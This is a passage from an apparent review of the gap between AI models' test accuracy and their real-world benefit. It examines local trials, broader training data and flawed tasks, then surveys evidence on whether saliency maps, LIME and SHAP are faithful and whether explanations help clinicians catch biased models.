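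The best response to this gap is to test the whole process where people will use the model. A hospital could run a classifier on its own patients without showing doctors the predictions, compare the predictions with the final diagnoses, and then hold a trial in which doctors see them. Such a study would not depend on whether results from elsewhere carry over.

But local tests need many cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know a classifier's sensitivity to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the true figure is about 80%. The usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 sick patients. If 2% of films show the disease, the hospital needs about 12,300 films. To measure sensitivity as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it needs about 123,000 films. A large hospital might manage this for common diseases, but a small one could not do it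 for rare diseases or small groups.

An accurate system can also fail to benefit patients. Afroogh and colleagues mention a system, Kuro, that was 90% accurate but engaged only 10% of its users. They use the case against people who want to reform explanation methods, but it is an equally good argument against certifying systems on accuracy alone. A less accurate model that doctors understand might help patients more than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against critics of this kind. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) treats accuracy, faithful explanation, user understanding and patient benefit as separate properties that each need their own evidence.

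A trial that measures patients' health can settle whether a model helps them, even if it doesn't explain why. Because it measures health and not the proxy label, it can also reveal that the model was trained to predict the wrong thing. A trial of the American health care algorithm would have repeated the algorithm's mistake if it had measured costs.

### Broader data and larger models

Some researchers think the gap is mostly a result of narrow training data. The scanner mark illustrates their argument. At the first hospital, the mark appears on 90% of pneumonia films and 10% of healthy ones, so a classifier that uses only the mark is right 90% of the time. Suppose developers add the same number of films from each of nine other hospitals, where the mark appears on half of all films regardless of illness. Across the ten hospitals, the mark appears on 54% of pneumonia films and 46% of healthy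 ones. A classifier that uses only the mark is then right 54% of the time, while one that uses the lungs might still reach 80%. Ordinary training would now favour the lungs, without anyone having to find the mark or record which films carry it.

Broader data helps here because it is more varied, not because there is more of it. Ten times as many films from the first hospital would leave the mark just as useful to the classifier as before. Varied data can also fail, because a network that can recognize the hospital could learn to use the mark only on films from the first one. Pooling can even create a shortcut, as it did when Zech and colleagues combined films from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

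The best-known evidence for broader data comes from ordinary pictures. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. When researchers switched the test images from standard photographs to sketches or objects in unusual positions, CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models with similar scores on the standard photographs. Its developers had not trained it specifically for any of these changes. Supporters of broader data hope for similar gains in medicine and elsewhere.

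*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a view, common among the heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will transform society regardless of the obstacles. Some of these executives predict a century of progress in the next few years. If they are right, a sufficiently capable system could presumably learn on its own to ignore an irrelevant scanner mark when diagnosing pneumonia, or to adjust to a new hospital.

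Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid improvement, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. A model's scores on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how well it will do on messier work in deployment.

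A model built on broad data can also be badly wrong in a particular place. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to detain before trial. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Yet Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the tool's data. The thresholds for detention are therefore far too low there, and courts detain too many people.

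A calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10% of people in the training data reoffend violently but only 1% do so locally, and that reoffenders have the same characteristics in both places, as do non-reoffenders. This is a label shift, and the correction multiplies the odds from the tool by the ratio of the local odds to the training odds:

local odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.039

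When the tool gives a person a 30% chance of reoffending, the real chance is about 4%. Supporters of broad data can correctly reply that the same formula fixes this without a new model, but someone must first record local outcomes and notice that the rates differ. Broad data would then reduce local work without making it unnecessary.

Missing data are harder to correct. Upstart, an online lender, learns who repays only from the people it lends to. HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people a company has already hired. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show either company what would have happened to the people it never observed. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at some cost, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

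### When the task is the problem

A hospital, court or employer uses a model as one part of a larger process, and the fault may lie in that process. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make this argument about fair machine learning research in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think fairness is a property of the whole system, including the people who act on the model's output, so nobody can establish it by studying the model alone.

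They name five mistakes that follow from ignoring the setting in which a tool is used. One, the framing trap, is to model too little of the system. A tool may come with a guarantee that courts will treat racial groups equally if they follow its recommendations, but judges do not always follow them. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants, and a judge releases a quarter of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants whom it flags. The judge then detains 22.5% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants, so the guarantee has not protected defendants from unequal treatment, even though the tool's recommendations were equal.

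The portability trap is assuming that a tool built for one social setting will suit another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but two courts may define fairness differently. Selbst and colleagues argue that robustness methods do not fully solve this problem because they represent a new setting only as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y). A change in what a judge does with a score, or in what a community considers fair, may not appear in that distribution.

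Their other traps are assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it, and forgetting that technology may not be the best answer. The last of these, the solutionism trap, appears in practical guidance such as UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*.

Wang and colleagues take the argument further for machine learning systems that predict a person's future and serve as the basis for a decision about that person, such as COMPAS. They call this predictive optimization and argue that these systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

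They mainly argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Advocates of prediction often use the example of an umbrella. A person who knows whether it will rain knows whether to carry one, and carrying it does not affect the weather. Few social decisions are like this. A school may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not help if the student's family is moving to another city. A court that sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. In such cases, a model can pass every accuracy test and still lead to the wrong action. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems.

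Some limits are mathematical. Suppose a tool flags defendants who are likely to be arrested again. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, it flags 80% of those who will be arrested again, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | People who will be arrested | People flagged | Flagged wrongly | Share of the others flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 of 500, or 20% |
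| Group B | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The tool is equally good for both groups on two measures, but an innocent member of Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group. Retraining can shift the inequality to a different measure but cannot eliminate it while the arrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Wang and colleagues conclude that deciding which inequality matters most is a political choice that people have to make.

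"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven objections, including wrong targets, distribution shift, limits on how well anyone can predict social outcomes, and people changing their behaviour to get a better score. To see how widely these objections apply, the paper searches 387 news reports, papers and other documents, identifies 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and examines eight closely. It finds at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. But it selects those cases partly because the decisions were so important, and partial evidence is a weak standard, so the result does not show how common or serious each fault is in general.

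Some AI products may not work at all. Raji and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), and Narayanan cites them when discussing hiring software in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026). Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. One tool, Retorio, gave the same video of a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan calls fairness work on such tools "a bandage for a bandage", since the tools distract employers from a hiring process that was already failing.

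The bookshelf example also shows that this argument can go too far. A model that rewards bookshelves has a technical fault. It has learned a shortcut, much like the classifier that reads a scanner mark or the pneumonia model that recognizes the hospital instead of the disease. We can identify the pneumonia model's fault without reforming the hospital, and finding pneumonia on an X-ray is plainly worthwhile. Narayanan accepts that organizations have fixed or abandoned some biased systems. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after finding gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

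Narayanan replies that such cases are few and that organizations acted only under public scrutiny or legal pressure. A technical repair may also fail to make a model useful. Developers could train a hiring model to ignore bookshelves, but if a short video contains no information about how well someone will do the job, the repaired model still cannot predict it. This reply is persuasive for predictions about what people will do, but much weaker for medical images, where the disease is already present and doctors can often confirm it. Wang and colleagues' own definition excludes systems that do not predict the future.

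Researchers can look beyond the model without rejecting AI. Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology, but expect people and organizations to change more slowly than its capabilities do. They criticize those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the useful next question is how to make trials faster without losing their value. Supporters of local testing face the same question, because a developer may replace a model before a hospital finishes its trial.

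The five views place the cause of the deployment gap in different parts of the process, so different evidence would count against each.

| View | Cause of the gap | What to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve explanations | Methods lack a clear purpose and proper tests | Define what each method is for and test it with its users | Faithful, well-tested explanations still do not help people find faults |
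| Use readable models | People rely on models they cannot inspect | Choose a readable model wherever it is about as accurate | Readable models are clearly less accurate, or experts miss the faults in them |
| Test outcomes | Developers test too little in real conditions | Run local trials, certify specific uses and keep auditing | Models pass local trials but then fail in ways an explanation would have revealed |
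| Broaden data and models | Training data are too narrow | Train larger models on more varied data | Such models lose as much accuracy in new places, or treat groups just as unequally |
| Question the task | The target, decision or institution is wrong | Change the process, or do not use a prediction | Technical repairs alone remove most of the harm |

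## Do explanations show what a model relies on?

If a heatmap highlights the lungs in an X-ray, the hospital needs to know whether the classifier used the lungs. Gradient saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are well-known feature attribution methods that are meant to answer this. They calculate different things, so a high score means something different in each.

### How the methods calculate their scores

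A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the network's score S for a class, near a particular image I₀, as a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each weight in w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel. A single backward pass through the network, the operation that training uses, computes all the slopes. The map shows the size of each slope but not its sign. It therefore marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, which may not be the pixels whose removal would affect it most.

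LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, removes whole parts instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it makes and uses the copies:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts missing, by deleting words or greying out patches.
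3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends.
4. Pick a few parts, perhaps ten, and fit the sum with those parts alone, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different coefficients in the sum. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in the method.

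SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The calculation starts from the model's average output, with no features known, and reveals the features one at a time in a random order. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when it appears, averaged over all possible orders:

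φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The scores always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

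Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scoring rule meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. Calculating the scores exactly is slow because even 20 features form more than a million sets. Most models also cannot run with missing inputs, so the software usually fills the gaps with values from other records.

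### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a lender has two models. One outputs 1 only if the applicant has both a steady income and collateral. The other averages the two features.

| | Neither | Income only | Collateral only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that requires both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model that averages | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Suppose an applicant has both features and is compared with a baseline applicant who has neither. In the model that requires both, adding the first feature leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each feature is added second in half of the orders, so its Shapley score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. In the averaging model, each feature adds ½ in either order, so its score is also ½.

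The two explanations are identical, but if the applicant lost their job, the first model's output would drop to 0 and the second's to ½. Both explanations are calculated correctly. However, the scores divide up the output's distance from the baseline, and don't show what the applicant wanted to know, which is how the output would change if one feature changed.

LIME can tell these models apart, but only if its neighbourhood is narrow enough. Suppose it uses each of the four possible copies once, with a weight of 1 for the original, a for a copy with one feature removed, and a² for the copy with both removed. The fitted coefficient of each feature is then 1/(1 + a) for the model that requires both features and always ½ for the averaging model. In a narrow neighbourhood, a is close to 0 and these coefficients are about 1 and ½, but in a wide one, a is close to 1 and both are about ½.

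### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is very general. Its theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

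Completeness can prevent an explanation from showing how a model's score changes with a feature, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, gives an applicant who earns $40,000 a score of 0.6, and has an average score of 0.5. Any complete method must then assign income the difference, 0.1. But near $40,000 the score could be rising with income, falling or flat. Income is assigned 0.1 in all three cases, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help.

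The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

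Under these assumptions, two models can behave in opposite ways near the input and still get the same score, because adjustments far from the input make up the difference. Suppose a user tries to judge from the score alone whether a model's output is rising or falling. Call the chance of recognizing a falling model the sensitivity, and the chance of recognizing a rising one the specificity, each for the model where the user does worst. Then:

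specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who tossed a coin and never looked at the model would do just as well.

This is a worst-case result, and real training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular tasks, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) did much better.

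No method did well on images. But those tests examined individual pixels, and people read heatmaps by region, so the results reveal little about whether a heatmap can highlight something as large as a scanner mark.

### Scrambled networks and dead salmon

Another way to test an explanation method is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This gradually erased everything the network had learned, so a faithful saliency map should have changed completely.

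Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores were soon scrambled, but people could still make out the bird in the picture.

In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. A person judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

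Defenders of saliency maps have two replies. The first is that most methods do better than this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. The second is that the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. This is a stronger test than a photograph of a single bird, where almost any map will trace the bird. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

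The replies are fair, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map could change along with the weights and still be wrong about both networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that the whole field needs this kind of control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In 1,000 tests for effects that don't exist, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

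Méloux and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the dead salmon study on BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found that parts of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on this activity could also predict the sentiment to some extent. The network had learned nothing about sentiment. Its activity still contained information about the words, but that is no evidence that the network used the information.

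Correcting for the number of tests removes the first false finding. To check for the second, researchers can run the same analysis on randomized networks and see whether the finding is stronger in the trained one. Twenty randomized networks can be enough. If the finding is stronger in the trained network than in all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

But even a well-controlled analysis may not have a single right answer, because several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" if it detects either the scanner's mark or the scanner's contrast. Covering the mark alone or correcting the contrast alone won't change the output, because the other feature is still there. A researcher who removes one feature at a time might conclude that neither matters, while another who tests whether each is enough by itself would find that both are.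 Only someone who removed both at once would discover how the classifier works.

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer and report every explanation that answers them equally well. Some opponents expect better methods to solve the problem without this statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, were statistical controls introduced one at a time.

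### Finding a planted shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts so they could check explanations against a known answer. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to the training images of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

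They then scored how similar the heatmaps were, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged X-ray: map against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged X-ray: map against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
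| Untagged X-ray: faulty network's map against the sound network's | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row supports the defenders. If a user suspects the tag and generates a map for a tagged X-ray, the map highlights the tag. The second row weakens that result, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault. Another type of method, which measures a network's response to a concept the user names, also detected the tag and raised fewer false alarms.

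The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this user. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because on their own scale three of the four methods gave the two networks only weakly similar maps, so the fault did affect the maps somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such effects and argues that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. A hospital, however, has only the network it bought and no copy without the fault to compare it with.

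But a real user would probably look at some tagged X-rays, so the third row describes an unusually hard case. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of online discussions. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but only 57% of pages from religious and atheist websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

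It is easy to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but other shortcuts are harder to spot. When Adebayo and colleagues used a blurred background as the shortcut, the attribution methods did poorly at revealing it, even to someone who knew about it. LIME has a similar weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain why.

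Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they could check its explanations against the features the models used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME can be faithful to simple text classifiers, which are much easier to approximate than large image networks.

### When explanations disagree

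Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same predictions and compared the results. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data:

- **Tables.** They trained a neural network on seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.
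- **Text.** On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Images.** LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between explanation methods at work. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another. In 86% of responses in a separate study, people either settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

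Explanation methods can disagree even when all of them are correct. In the lending example, if the model that requires both features multiplies them together, each feature has a gradient of 1 and a Shapley score of ½. Both numbers are correct because they measure different things, but software presents both as "importance", so a user who needs one may get the other.

For the same reason, making the methods agree would not make them faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests treating the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. More agreement may spare users some confusion, but several methods can agree and still miss the shortcut a model relies on.

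A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured each word's importance by deleting it, then made small edits to the text and measured again. The most important word changed in 47% of cases for two older text models and 12.5% for four larger language models. It rarely changed when the edits replaced words with synonyms. It often changed when they deleted words at random, perhaps partly because the deleted words included the most important one. These figures measure whether explanations stay the same, so they don't show whether the explanations are correct.

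### Features that overlap

Many features in real data are correlated. Loan amount and monthly repayment, for instance, usually rise together. SHAP software often treats features as independent when it fills in missing values, so it may run the model on a tiny loan with enormous repayments. The model's output for such a loan may mean very little.

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, tested how much correlation between features affects explanations. They generated artificial data with 50 features, trained four types of model, and used SHAP, LIME and two other popular methods to rank the features. With independent features, the rankings almost perfectly matched the coefficients that had generated the data. With correlated features, the typical rank correlation between the two fell to between 0.3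 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 runs it was negative. The correlations between features were mostly weak, with a median of about 0.2.

This result is a warning for anyone who uses explanations to learn about the world, but it does not directly measure faithfulness. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, and a trained model may work differently from that process. If loan amount drives defaults but the model has learned to use monthly repayment instead, a faithful explanation should rank monthly repayment first.

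*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that overlapping features create a further conflict, between ranking features faithfully and ranking them consistently across training runs. If two features are interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run on the same data may produce one that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. No method can avoid both problems unless it sometimes declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved this with a computer-checked proof and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

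They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP scores, which makes the feature rankings stable and gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features can predict defaults. But a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the one model the lender used, and the average may describe that model badly.

Conditional SHAP, a version that takes correlations into account, has a different flaw, which is that it can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only loan amount, and repayment is always proportional to loan amount. Either feature is enough to determine the prediction, so each gets half the credit. An auditor who used this method to look for discrimination could accuse a model of using race when it used only something correlated with race.

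The opposite error is possible too: as Krishna and colleagues note, explanations can be made to look fair when the model is not.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Covering a scanner mark is a test of this kind. For a single feature, the paper gives the chance of detecting a dependence with n runs:

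sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that must change together. The paper estimates about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. That is feasible for one suspected mark, but not for every possible combination of pixels.

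Direct tests also have the same problem with the classifier that responds to either the mark or the contrast. A developer who changes only the mark will see the same output, because the contrast is still there, and will wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the mark.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, make the best argument for looking inside the model as well. Two classifiers might read the lungs in the same way, except that one also responds to a scanner mark. If no film in the test set has the mark, their outputs are identical, so no measure of accuracy or confidence can tell them apart. The one that responds to the mark then fails at a hospital whose scanner leaves it. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such faults requires evidence about how it reaches its decisions.

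Their proof shows that ordinary test data is not enough, though many supporters of outcome testing rely on it alone. Direct tests can still work, because a developer who adds the mark to some films will see the second classifier's answers change without having to inspect the network. But the developer has to think of the mark first. A gradient map could in principle flag the spot even if the developer hadn't thought of the mark, provided the network responds to a faint trace of it as well as to the whole mark. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted tags, the maps of untagged X-rays gave no such clear warning.

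## Do explanations help people catch a faulty or biased model?

Even a faithful explanation helps a patient only if someone reads it, realizes that the model is wrong and overrules it. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them a model with a known fault and comparing those who see explanations with those who don't.

### A trial with biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of respiratory failure, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For each patient, they read the symptoms and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease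 (COPD).

The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

There were three biased models, and each clinician saw only one of them. According to the trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, they worked like this:

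- One always gave a high chance of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- One always gave a high chance of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- One always gave a high chance of COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter, a shortcut much like the scanner mark.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
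|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The best estimate is that heatmaps undid about a fifth of the damage, but the top of the interval would mean nearly two-thirds, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit.

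Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that the team had expected clinicians to notice when a heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas and stop relying on the model. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs because the model was responding to signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect with models that exaggerated the risk.

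The participants may have been unprepared for the task. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 34. They were answering an online survey, whereas on a ward they could have ordered another test or asked a colleague, though they might also have had less time to study a heatmap.

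### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments in which people had to choose the right category for each case. The main comparison covers 7,706 participants who got AI advice with or without an explanation.

Explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of the people without them, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

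Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the 17 studies at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in the four at high risk it was 0.28. The weaker studies often did not explain how they assigned people to groups, or they excluded some participants afterwards. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled effect is 0.07 and no longer significant.

Haag also reports a much larger effect of 0.52, but this compares people who had AI advice and explanations with people who had no AI. Most of that benefit could come from the advice. The same comparison in the Michigan trial gives a gain of 4.4 points, but clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model without heatmaps.

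The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag's figures also average accuracy over the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it more often will raise this average, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

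An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed this pattern. Participants received advice from an AI that used several types of data and was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations.

| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
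| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by how often the AI was right. With the added information it is 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9. Participants did better overall because they followed the AI more often, but they became worse at rejecting its mistakes.

This matters most for groups that a model serves badly. If the AI were right for only 30% of the patients in some group and people responded to its advice at the same rates as before, the added information would lower the share of correct responses in that group from 51% to 48%. An explanation could therefore improve average accuracy while widening a fairness gap.

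### Trust and safety in medical imaging

Medical researchers have mostly studied whether clinicians like explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 33 that measured understanding, 25 found that explanations improved it.

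Only six studies explicitly measured safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it got wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

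The review's figures on accuracy look better, with 23 of 34 studies reporting an improvement, but some of these improvements include the effect of the AI's predictions as well as its explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with predictions alone, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of a heatmap were for the worse.

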